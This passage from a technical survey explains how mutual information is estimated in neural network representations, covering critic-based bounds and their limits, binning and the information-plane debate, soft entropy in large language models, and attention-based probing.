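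The best-known estimator of this kind is KSG, published by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger in 2004. It matches its distances so that much of this error cancels, but that does not help when the distances barely reflect the property. Suppose all 768 coordinates are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and the sign of the first one determines whether the word is a noun or a verb. A linear probe can recover the tag by putting all its weight on that coordinate. But the coordinate contributes so little to the distance that a token's nearest neighbour among 10,000 shares its tag only about 54% of the time, which provides almost none of the 1 bit of information the vector carries about the tag.

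In high dimensions, adding data improves the estimate very slowly. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that if each coordinate spans a range $A$ and the density has details as small as $a$, an accurate estimate needs far more than $(A/a)^d$ samples, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions of the two variables. They note that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions. The sample-size argument assumes that the data fill the space, which is not true of much real data.

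### Estimators that train a critic

Neural estimators avoid estimating densities. They use the fact that mutual information is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$I(S;R) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of true pairs, each a sentence with its own vector, and $Q$ is the distribution of shuffled pairs, in which the vector comes from a randomly chosen sentence. Both are easy to sample. The easier it is to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, the more information the vectors carry about the sentences. The formulas below use natural logarithms, so their results are in nats.

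A *critic* is a function $f(s,r)$ that scores a pair. Any bounded critic gives a lower bound on the information, which Donsker and Varadhan proved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{f}\right].$$

The proof reweights the shuffled pairs by their scores. Let $\tilde{Q} = Q\,e^{f}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}]$, which is again a probability distribution. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln \frac{\tilde{Q}}{Q}\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \tilde{Q}).$$

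The first term on the right is the bound, and the last term is never negative. The bound equals the mutual information when $\tilde{Q} = P$, which happens when $f = \ln (P/Q)$. A perfect critic therefore scores each pair by how much more likely it is as a true pair than as a shuffled one.

The common estimators train a neural network as the critic and differ in what they maximise:

$$
\begin{aligned}
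\text{MINE:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{f}\right] \\
\text{NWJ:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{f-1}\right] \\
\text{InfoNCE:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{f(s_i,r_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s_i,r_j)}}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound directly. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm in that bound with a straight line that is never below it, since $\ln u \le u/e$, so for the same critic its bound is never tighter than MINE's. InfoNCE takes a batch of $K$ true pairs, and for each sentence the critic must pick out the right vector from all $K$ vectors in the batch.

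### Why no sample can guarantee a large value

The weak point of these bounds is the average of $e^{f}$ over shuffled pairs, because a few very rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it. McAllester and Stratos use this to derive a limit. Suppose the critic's scores range from 0 to $F$, and take the most favourable sample possible, in which all $N$ true pairs score $F$ and all $N$ shuffled pairs score 0. The estimate is then $F$. But an event with probability $1/N$ fails to appear in $N$ draws with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least 1/4 for $N \ge 2$. One shuffled pair in $N$ might therefore score $F$ without the sample showing it, in which case the true average of $e^{f}$ is at least $e^{F}/N$. A bound that allows for this can be no higher than

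$$F - \ln\frac{e^{F}}{N} = \ln N.$$

The same idea gives a proof that covers every possible estimator, even one that knows $P$ exactly and only has to sample from $Q$. Suppose a method produces a number $B$ that, for any distributions, exceeds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Mix a little of $P$ into $Q$:

$$Q' = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)Q + \tfrac{1}{N}P.$$

Since $Q'$ is everywhere at least $P/N$, the divergence of $P$ from $Q'$ is at most $\ln N$. The method can therefore return more than $\ln N$ on samples from $Q'$ with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least 1/4, all $N$ draws from $Q'$ come from the $Q$ part, and such a sample has the same distribution as $N$ draws from $Q$. The probability that the method returns more than $\ln N$ on samples from $Q$ is therefore at most $4\delta$, however large the true divergence is.

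For mutual information estimated from $N$ true pairs, McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit. Take any method whose output is, for every distribution, a valid lower bound with probability at least 99%. Given at least 50 samples, its output is at most

$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with probability at least 96%. The proof relies on mutual information never exceeding entropy. For any distribution with very many possible values, they construct one with only about $N^2$ values that produces the same pattern of repeats in nearly every sample of size $N$. The entropy of the second distribution is about $2\ln N$ plus a constant, and the method cannot tell which of the two it is looking at.

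With a million samples, the guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can therefore be at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Guaranteeing 120 bits would take about $10^{17}$ samples. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. The proof applied a standard inequality using the range of the critic's scores, when it needed the range of their exponentials.

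The theorem does not apply to methods that assume something about the distribution, and an estimate without a guarantee can still be right. The theorem also hardly restricts probing with labels, because even at 50 samples the limit is about 18 bits, far above the maximum of 4.09 bits for 17 tags.

It does matter for methods that learn representations by maximising such a bound. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) argue in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that these methods often produce incomplete representations when the mutual information is large. For example, a network trained to match frames of a video only has to encode a few of the objects in the scene, because these are enough to distinguish the right frame from a random sample of others.

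### Bias in InfoNCE, variance in NWJ

InfoNCE is stable, but it cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size $K$. The denominator in its formula is the average of $K$ terms, all positive, one of which is the true pair's $e^{f(s_i,r_i)}$. The denominator is therefore at least $1/K$ of the numerator, so the ratio is at most $K$ and its logarithm is at most $\ln K$. With a batch of 128 pairs, InfoNCE cannot exceed 7 bits, a limit that Abdelaleem and colleagues observe in their experiments.

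Staying below this cap does not make the value right. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a tighter limit. If the true divergence is $D$ bits, InfoNCE cannot exceed

$$D - \log_2\left(\frac{2^{D}-1}{K} + 1\right).$$

For a true value of 2 bits, this is 1.19 bits with $K = 4$ and 1.93 bits with $K = 64$. It is below the true value for every finite batch, even with a perfect critic.

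NWJ has no such cap, but its variance grows exponentially with the information. With the best possible critic, $e^{f-1}$ equals $P/Q$, whose average over shuffled pairs is exactly 1. Its variance is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\left(\tfrac{P}{Q}\right)^2\right] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\tfrac{P}{Q}\right] - 1 \;\ge\; e^{I} - 1,$$

where the last step uses Jensen's inequality. Averaging over $N$ shuffled pairs divides the variance by $N$. With 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 1.5 nats when the true information is 10 nats, and at least 220 nats when it is 20. Most samples miss the rare pairs altogether and give a value slightly too high, while an occasional sample gives an enormously negative one.

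MINE has a similar problem. A variant called SMILE reduces the variance by clipping the critic's scores before exponentiating them, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. In a test by Abdelaleem and colleagues where the true mutual information was 8 bits, SMILE greatly overestimated it as the sample grew.

### Subtracting two entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose giving up the guarantee. Their difference-of-entropies estimator fits one model that predicts the sentence on its own and another that predicts it from the vector, then subtracts their cross-entropies:

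$$\hat{I}(S;R) = H_q(S) - H_q(S \mid R).$$

Like the estimated gain, this difference can be too high or too low. Its advantage is that a cross-entropy is an ordinary average of losses, so if no single loss exceeds $F$, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $F/\sqrt{N}$, even when the entropy is large.

They compared the estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors with known mutual information, using batches of 128 pairs. All figures are in nats.

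| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

InfoNCE stops at 4.85, which is $\ln 128$. These results are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each estimator to get as close as possible to the true value. They report that the first three estimators are highly unstable and usually do worse. The comparison also favours the difference-of-entropies estimator, because its models had the right or nearly right shape for the data.

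On real text, with language and translation models, the estimator gave 120.34 bits for pairs of related news articles and 54.72 bits for pairs of translated sentences. For shuffled pairs it gave −2.38 and −2.64 bits, close to the correct value of zero. The shuffled results rule out the kind of failure seen with cell counts, but they do not show how accurate the two large values are, because each model's excess may be different on true pairs.

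If the other variable is a label, the model that predicts it from the vector is a probe, and the estimate is the bound that Pimentel and colleagues use.

A critic for labels is also a probe in disguise. Given a critic $f(y,r)$, the formula

$$q(y \mid r) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{f(y,r)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{f(y',r)}}$$

turns its scores into probabilities for the tags, and the bound from this probe is

$$H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(y,r) - \ln \sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{f(y',r)}\right].$$

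The Donsker–Varadhan bound for the same critic takes the logarithm after averaging over the vectors instead of before. By Jensen's inequality, its subtracted term is at least as large as the probe's, so the probe's bound is at least as tight. Training a critic instead of a probe still requires choosing an architecture, an optimiser and a stopping point, and the resulting bound is no better.

Another approach starts from a classifier's error rate. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, consider neuroscience experiments in which a classifier has to tell from brain activity which of $k$ randomly chosen stimuli a person saw. Estimates based on Fano's inequality, the classic link between error and information, cannot exceed $\log k$. Zheng and Benjamini show that in high dimensions, under certain conditions, the error of the best possible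 classifier depends only on $k$ and the mutual information. For two stimuli, the relationship reduces to

$$\text{error} \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\sqrt{I}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $I$ is in nats. An error of 16% therefore implies about 1 nat, although two classes alone could reveal at most 0.69. The method suits noisy signals with little information. As the error approaches zero, the estimate goes to infinity, so it is of little use for a noiseless network that gives every input its own vector.

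### What benchmarks find

Testing an estimator requires data whose mutual information is known. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, built such data by pairing images of the same class. If two images share only their class, and the class is always recognisable, their mutual information equals the entropy of the class, which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes.

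The tests included nearest-neighbour estimators, critics and MINDE, which uses diffusion models (networks that learn to remove noise from data step by step). MINDE learns to denoise one variable both with and without access to the other, and the more this access changes the denoising, the higher the estimate. The table gives the error in nats when the true mutual information is 2.3 nats. The MNIST column uses raw images of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 columns use vectors that a trained image network computed from small photographs.

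| Estimator | MNIST, 784 pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 dimensions | CIFAR-10, 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG (nearest neighbour) | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| WKL (nearest neighbour) | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.51 | 0.12 | numerical failure |

KSG was almost exact at 16 dimensions, while WKL, which also uses neighbour distances, missed all of the information. The neural critics handled 512 dimensions easily once a trained network had separated the classes, but they failed on raw CIFAR-10 images. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even when using neural estimators.

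The ranking changed at high values of mutual information. On synthetic data with 64 dimensions and 128 nats of information, MINDE recovered about 100 nats, far more than the critics could. But when Foresti and colleagues transformed each coordinate to follow a uniform distribution, MINDE recovered only about 50. This transformation is invertible and acts on each coordinate separately, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged, and the whole drop is estimation error. They conclude that there is "no universal winner", since each type of estimator beats the others on some data.

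Part of the difficulty is that mutual information is very sensitive to small errors when two variables are almost perfectly correlated. Two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ share $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats, which is 6.56 nats at $\rho = 0.999999$. Underestimating the correlation by one millionth gives 6.21 nats, and overestimating it by the same amount gives infinity. Single-precision arithmetic is accurate only to about that level. Such values are hard to estimate even for someone who knows that the data are Gaussian and only has to estimate the correlation.

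Ryu and colleagues tested estimators on BERT's vectors for film reviews, using batches of 64 and known mutual information of between 2 and 10 bits. Ordinary InfoNCE cannot exceed 6 bits at that batch size. Their modified version, InfoNCE-anchor, came closest to the true values. InfoNCE trains the critic only to identify the right candidate. Multiplying the exponentiated scores of all candidates by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the critic learns $P/Q$ only up to such a factor. InfoNCE-anchor adds the option that none of the candidates is right, which fixes the scale. Averaging the critic's estimate of $\ln(P/Q)$ over true pairs then gives an estimate of mutual information that has no cap but is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

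InfoNCE-anchor's better estimates of mutual information did not lead to better representations. When Ryu and colleagues trained image networks with each objective, a linear probe on the resulting vectors reached 65.74% accuracy with InfoNCE-anchor and 65.98% with InfoNCE.

### When a high-dimensional estimate can be trusted

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the difficulty of estimating mutual information depends on the number of dimensions through which two variables are related, not on the number of coordinates. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits. When the dependence ran through 10 hidden dimensions, InfoNCE's estimate was close to 4 bits with only 256 samples. With 100 hidden dimensions, the estimate was too low even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, it stayed far below 4 bits because each dimension carried only 0.008 bits, too little for the critic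 to distinguish from chance.

A proposed way to check an estimate is to split the data first into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, estimating the information on each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, one extrapolates to an infinite sample; if it curves, one reports that the estimation failed. The procedure also involves increasing the number of internal dimensions in the critic until the estimate stops rising. On noisy pairs of MNIST digits, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits with 16,384 samples, against a true value of about 3.3.

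One method stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but reports the estimate on the training data at that point. This gives up the guarantee that comes with held-out data. Tests of the method found no significant overestimates, but a straight line in its check does not prove that the critic is good enough, because a critic that is too simple can give a stable wrong answer.

Part-of-speech probing meets the condition of few hidden dimensions. Everything a vector reveals about which of 17 tags a word has is contained in the 17 tag probabilities given that vector, and 16 numbers are enough to specify them because they add up to 1. But computing those 16 numbers from the vector is what a probe is trained to do. What a vector reveals about a whole sentence generally can't be summarized in so few numbers, because every detail of the sentence counts.

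The most recent approach is to train the estimator in advance. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes a whole dataset as input and outputs its mutual information. They used 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. Users can then get an estimate from a single pass through the network, without training anything themselves. On datasets with 300 to 500 samples, MIST had a mean squared error of 0.28 for types of distribution seen in training, compared with 27 for KSG. For new types, MIST's error was 8.8 and KSG's was 43. An error of 8.8 still means that a typical estimate is off by about 3 nats, on data with true values between 0 and 40.

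BERT's 768 dimensions are far outside the range MIST was trained on, and Gritsai and colleagues found that MIST struggles when a new type of distribution also has more dimensions than the training data. MIST also failed basic consistency tests, as its estimates did not reliably double for two independent copies of a dataset or satisfy the data-processing inequality. A researcher who used it to compare a network's layers could not tell whether a rise in the estimate from one layer to the next came from the network or from the estimator.

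## Estimating information by dividing the representation space into cells

The oldest way to measure information without training a classifier is to divide the space of vectors into cells, treat each cell as a symbol, and count how often each label occurs with each symbol. This method fails on BERT's 768-number vectors because almost every token lands in its own cell. The first researchers to use it on neural networks therefore studied very small ones.

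### The information plane

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used counting to follow networks through training. For each layer they computed the information its vectors $R$ carry about the input, $I(X;R)$, and about the correct label, $I(Y;R)$. They plotted the two values as a point on what they called the *information plane*. The idea came from information bottleneck theory, in which the best representation minimises

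$$I(X;R) - \beta\, I(Y;R).$$

Such a representation discards as much information about the input as possible while keeping what helps predict the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible input patterns, and had to produce a yes-or-no answer that the input determined almost completely. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Nearly all the neurons used the tanh function, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal intervals, called bins, and replaced each neuron's output with the number of its bin. Two input patterns share a cell in a layer if they produce outputs in the same bin for every neuron in that layer. Because Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could run all 4,096 patterns through the network, their counts had no sampling error.

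In 50 networks with different starting weights, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second stage the compression phase. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, and suggested that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

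### Why the true information cannot fall

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in these networks the true value of $I(X;R)$ cannot change during training. The tanh function never maps two different numbers to the same output. For all but a negligible set of weights, a tanh layer therefore gives each of the 4,096 patterns its own vector. As in the equal-information result of Pimentel and colleagues, the vector then determines the input, so

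$$I(X;R) = H(X) = \log_2 4096 = 12 \text{ bits}$$

in every layer and at every epoch. The information about the label is constant for the same reason.

With continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite. Suppose the input is a random real number between 0 and 1 and a neuron copies it. The first $k$ binary digits of the neuron's output give $k$ bits of information about the input, and the output has infinitely many digits. The mutual information is still infinite if the neuron applies any other continuous, invertible function instead of copying.

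Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore plotted a different quantity, the information between the input and the binned vector. A deterministic network leaves no uncertainty about the bins once the input is known, so this quantity is just the entropy of the bins:

$$I(X;\mathrm{bin}(R)) = H(\mathrm{bin}(R)).$$

The estimated information depends on the size of the bins, which are not part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves of estimated information with smaller and smaller bins, and they flattened out at 12 bits.

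### What the binned value tracks

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explain the compression phase with a single hidden neuron. The input $X$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the neuron computes $\tanh(wX)$ for some weight $w$. One can work out the entropy of the bins exactly from the normal distribution. These are the values in bits for equal bins between −1 and 1:

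| Weight $w$ | 30 bins | 300 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The true information is infinite in every row. With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins around zero. As the weight grows, they spread over the whole range. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins, so the entropy approaches 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimated information in a tanh network rises and then falls.

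The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a more common function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its output has no upper limit. In the same one-neuron model, its binned information keeps growing with the weight. Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment with ReLU layers and found no compression in them. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using an estimator that replaces bins with a smooth density. Compression in tanh networks was about as strong when each training step used the full dataset, which removes the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. They also found that networks without compression could generalise well.

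Goldfeld and colleagues made the true information finite by adding a little Gaussian noise to every neuron during both training and measurement. Two inputs are then hard to tell apart if the distance between their vectors is smaller than the typical size of the noise. In their smallest example, one noisy tanh neuron learns to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. The neuron carries 2 bits about the input while its four outputs are far enough apart to distinguish. Training then pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together at one end of the range, and once the noise makes them indistinguishable, the neuron carries only 0.81 bits, the entropy of a three-to-one split.

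In larger noisy networks too, the information fell when vectors of the same class moved closer together, and the binned entropy followed roughly the same curve. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments had measured clustering. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters from forming, and the compression disappeared too. With the penalty, the network was slightly more accurate on test data (98% versus 97%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks generalise because they compress.

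Clustering is worth measuring, but binning measures it well only in very small layers. Goldfeld and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on handwritten digits. Even with only two bins per neuron, almost every one of the 10,000 test images fell in its own cell, in every layer and at every epoch. The entropy therefore stayed at about $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits, even though the distances between images showed clear clusters in the later layers.

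Networks with binary neurons need no binning, since their vectors are already symbols, but counting those symbols still underestimates entropy when there are too few samples. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, with 1,000 samples of random binary vectors, the estimated entropy falls below the true entropy from about eight neurons onwards and levels off at $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits.

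The choice of bins matters even when there is enough data. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) compares 30, 100 and 256 bins on the same networks and finds that the estimates rise with the number of bins, though the two phases stay visible in layers where they can be distinguished. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the bins to the distribution of each layer's activity, which gives markedly different results from equal-width bins. The true value is the same throughout training, so it cannot be used to decide which results are better.

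### Clusters and soft cells

Dividing each coordinate into bins is impractical for a Transformer such as BERT. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, instead grouped a Transformer's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each cluster is treated as a symbol. Few cells are empty because the centres are placed according to the data, and the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of clusters. Their Transformer had 6 layers and vectors of 512 coordinates. On a model with 64 layers, one would have to run k-means separately for every layer and every stage of training, then pass the data through the model again to assign the vectors.

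Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, introduced a cheaper method called soft entropy, which *Learning is Forgetting* applies to large language models. It gives each vector a share in every cell:

1. Divide each vector by its length, $\bar{r} = r/\lVert r \rVert$, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw $m$ random directions $w_1,\dots,w_m$ of length 1. *Learning is Forgetting* uses 100.
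3. Compute the cosine between the vector and each direction, divide by a temperature $\varepsilon$, and apply a softmax:

$$a_i(r) = \frac{\exp(\bar{r}\cdot w_i/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\bar{r}\cdot w_j/\varepsilon)}.$$

4. Average these shares over all tokens to get a distribution $\hat{p}$ over the directions.
5. Compute the entropy $H(\hat{p})$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the tokens with each label $y$, and subtract the average of the resulting entropies, weighted by how common each label is:

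$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{\log m}\left[H(\hat{p}) - \sum_y p(y)\,H(\hat{p}_y)\right].$$

The paper averages the result over all layers. The estimate takes only one pass through the model because it doesn't require storing the vectors or fitting anything to them.

If noun vectors spread their shares evenly over 50 of the directions and verb vectors over the other 50, the overall entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits and the entropy within each part of speech is 5.64 bits. Dividing the 1-bit difference by 6.64 gives a score of 0.15.

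### Why the temperature matters

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given vector. Their cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for a vector with 4,096 coordinates. At a temperature of 1, a direction one standard deviation above the average would get only 1.6% more weight than an average one, so each token's shares would be almost equal across all 100 directions. The overall entropy and the entropies within each label would all be close to the maximum, and their difference would be close to zero, whatever the vectors contained.

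At a temperature near zero, each vector would put all its weight on the nearest direction, which amounts to counting in 100 hard cells. *Learning is Forgetting* chooses a value in between. The softmax in effect blurs each vector into a smooth bump on the sphere. The paper sets the temperature so that the divergence of a single bump from a uniform distribution equals $\log m$, the largest value that $m$ directions can register. In high dimensions this gives approximately

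$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\ln m}}.$$

For 4,096 coordinates and 100 directions, that is about 0.005. A direction one standard deviation above the average now gets about 21 times the weight of an average one. This factor does not depend on $d$, so the method works the same way for models whose vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

### Compression in large language models

OLMo2 is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from many stages of training. *Learning is Forgetting* runs the 7-billion-parameter version on 10,000 samples of web text and computes two scores at each checkpoint. "Complexity" is the soft-entropy information between a token's vector and the input up to that token. "Expressivity" is the information between the vector and the text that follows. Most long contexts occur only once, so the paper shortens the input and the following text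 to between one and four tokens each.

Complexity and expressivity both rise early in training. Later, as the model's prediction loss begins to level off, complexity falls. With a single token on each side, expressivity holds steady during this decline, as information bottleneck theory predicts, but with three or four tokens it falls too. The 32-billion-parameter model follows the same path, while the 1-billion-parameter model fails to compress and drifts slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

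Goldfeld and colleagues' objection also applies here. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a decoder-only transformer gives every prompt its own vector before, during and after training. The true information between a token and its vector is therefore the entropy of the token, which training cannot change. The trajectory shows how the directions of the vectors regroup. This regrouping is a real change in the network, but it loses no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality.

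The paper also compares its measures for 47 open models with the models' average performance on six benchmarks. The table gives Spearman correlations, with complexity and expressivity based on single tokens.

| Score | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

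To compute preference information, the paper uses prompts with two answers, one of which raters preferred, and labels each answer "preferred" or "rejected". In the models with the highest scores, the representations of preferred and rejected answers point in more clearly different directions. The correlation of 0.76 is strong for a measure that requires no training or benchmark questions. But the paper notes that the preferred answers in this dataset are often also more relevant or more correct. A capable model may separate the answers because it can tell right from wrong ones, so the result is weak evidence that human preference itself matters for performance.

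### What soft entropy leaves out

Soft entropy cannot detect a property encoded only in the length of a vector, because step 1 removes length. *Learning is Forgetting* cites evidence that length mostly reflects word frequency, so this may matter little for some purposes, but anyone asking whether a model represents word frequency would get a misleading answer. Adding the same large vector to every representation would also lower the score, because they would all point in nearly the same direction. The true information would stay the same, since one can subtract the vector again.

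Soft entropy also barely detects a property confined to a few coordinates. Suppose the earlier vector of independent normal numbers, in which the sign of the first coordinate separates nouns from verbs, had 4,096 coordinates instead of 768. Reversing that sign would typically change the cosine with a random direction by only about 0.0005, a tenth of the temperature. Soft entropy would measure less than 0.002 bits of the 1 bit that a linear probe can recover. A low score therefore means that the representations do not differ much in overall direction between labels, and a probe may still find the property easily.

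The normalised units make it hard to see how coarse the method is. The highest single-token complexity among the open models was 0.15, or about 1 bit, but a vector that identifies its token among tens of thousands carries far more. A score for preference information cannot exceed 0.15, because a label with two values has at most 1 bit of entropy. The scores can be used to rank models, and the paper claims only that its estimates are useful for comparisons on the same data.

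Rare labels bias the score upwards. Suppose each vector were assigned only to its nearest direction, and the vectors overall used all 100 directions equally. A label with ten tokens could then cover at most ten directions, so its entropy would be at most 3.32 bits, compared with 6.64 overall. Such labels would appear to carry at least 3.32 bits even if they were shuffled at random. Soft shares reduce this bias but do not remove it, because the average of a few tokens' shares is more uneven than the average of millions.

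The bias matters most for longer contexts, since a given sequence of three tokens is much rarer than a single token. *Learning is Forgetting* measures optimal compression by dividing expressivity by complexity, with 1 as the ideal. It finds that models come closer to 1 when it uses longer contexts, which the bias may partly explain. If nearly every context were unique, both scores would reach the same ceiling, and the ratio would be 1 for any model, including an untrained one. The paper checks that its estimates for up to three tokens begin to settle by 5,000 samples, and warns that those for four tokens are noisy. Shuffling the labels while keeping their frequencies, then recomputing both scores, would measure the bias directly. The preference result is much less susceptible to the bias, because that result involves only two labels with thousands of examples each.

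### Learned codes

One can also train a network to choose the cells. *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) studies how far ahead a language model plans. This requires estimating the mutual information between two blocks of hidden states, for example those computed before the answer begins and those computed while the model writes a later part of it. A block can span many tokens and layers, so its size varies.

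Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). Its encoder turns each block into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the block from that entry. The entry's number serves as the block's symbol. The researchers then counted how often each pair of symbols occurred together and computed the mutual information from the counts.

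Researchers applied the method to small GPT-style models trained on an artificial grammar, finding paths through graphs, and ordinary text. On tasks that require planning, the states before the answer carried information about tokens well beyond the next one. On the grammar, the information mostly concerned tokens near the next one. The states also held information about correct answers that the model did not give.

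The VQ-VAE is a trained model, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that mutual information avoids the main problem with probes because it introduces no new model. The VQ-VAE isn't trained on the quantity of interest, so it cannot learn the task as a probe can, but its training determines what the code keeps. A feature that contributes little to reconstructing the block may be missing from the code even if the language model depends on it.

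Counting pairs also takes a lot of data. With 100 codes for each block there are 10,000 possible pairs, and 10,000 samples of two unrelated blocks would appear to share about 0.8 bits. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each estimate by the largest one in the same analysis and interpret only the relative sizes, since the absolute values depend on codebook size. The upward bias from limited data is roughly equal across comparisons if the sample and codebooks stay the same size, but it makes weaker relationships look closer to the strongest than they are.

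### Measuring attention scores one at a time

Counting and density estimation work well in one dimension, so they suit parts of the network that produce single numbers. *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses attention scores, which determine how much each token's vector draws on every other token. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head computes one score for a pair of tokens. The property being probed is the dependency label, the grammatical relation between the two words.

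*IPBP*, the code released with the paper, collects the scores for word pairs whose relation is known. For each head, it estimates the density $f(a \mid y)$ of the scores $a$ among pairs with relation $y$ using kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each observed score and adds the bumps up. As in the nearest-neighbour estimator, the information that the head's score carries about the relation is the average of $\log_2 \frac{f(a \mid y)}{f(a)}$, where $f(a)$ is the density over all pairs.

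Applying Bayes' rule to the same densities gives the probability of each relation for a new pair of words, and the code uses such probabilities to extract whole labelled trees. None of this requires training a network. Liu and colleagues tested the method on several open language models and report that it performed well compared with many competing methods, including trained networks.

The researcher still has to choose the width of the bumps, which affects the estimate much as bin size does. With one number per head, however, a few thousand word pairs are enough to estimate a density, and the researcher can check the fit by plotting it. Looking at heads one at a time can miss information they carry only in combination, as in the earlier example where two signs reveal the label only when compared. Attention scores also describe how the network moves information between tokens, so a high estimate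 shows that a head attends differently to subjects and objects, but not whether the resulting vectors record the relation.

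## Measuring geometry instead of fitting a classifier

Some methods describe how the vectors are arranged without estimating probabilities. Zhou and Srikumar's DirectProbe checks whether boundaries can separate the vectors of different labels. Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions. Information Imbalance measures whether vectors that are close in one representation are also close in another.

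### Clusters that keep labels apart

Training a probe picks one classifier out of the many that would fit the data. The set of all classifiers that fit is the *version space*:

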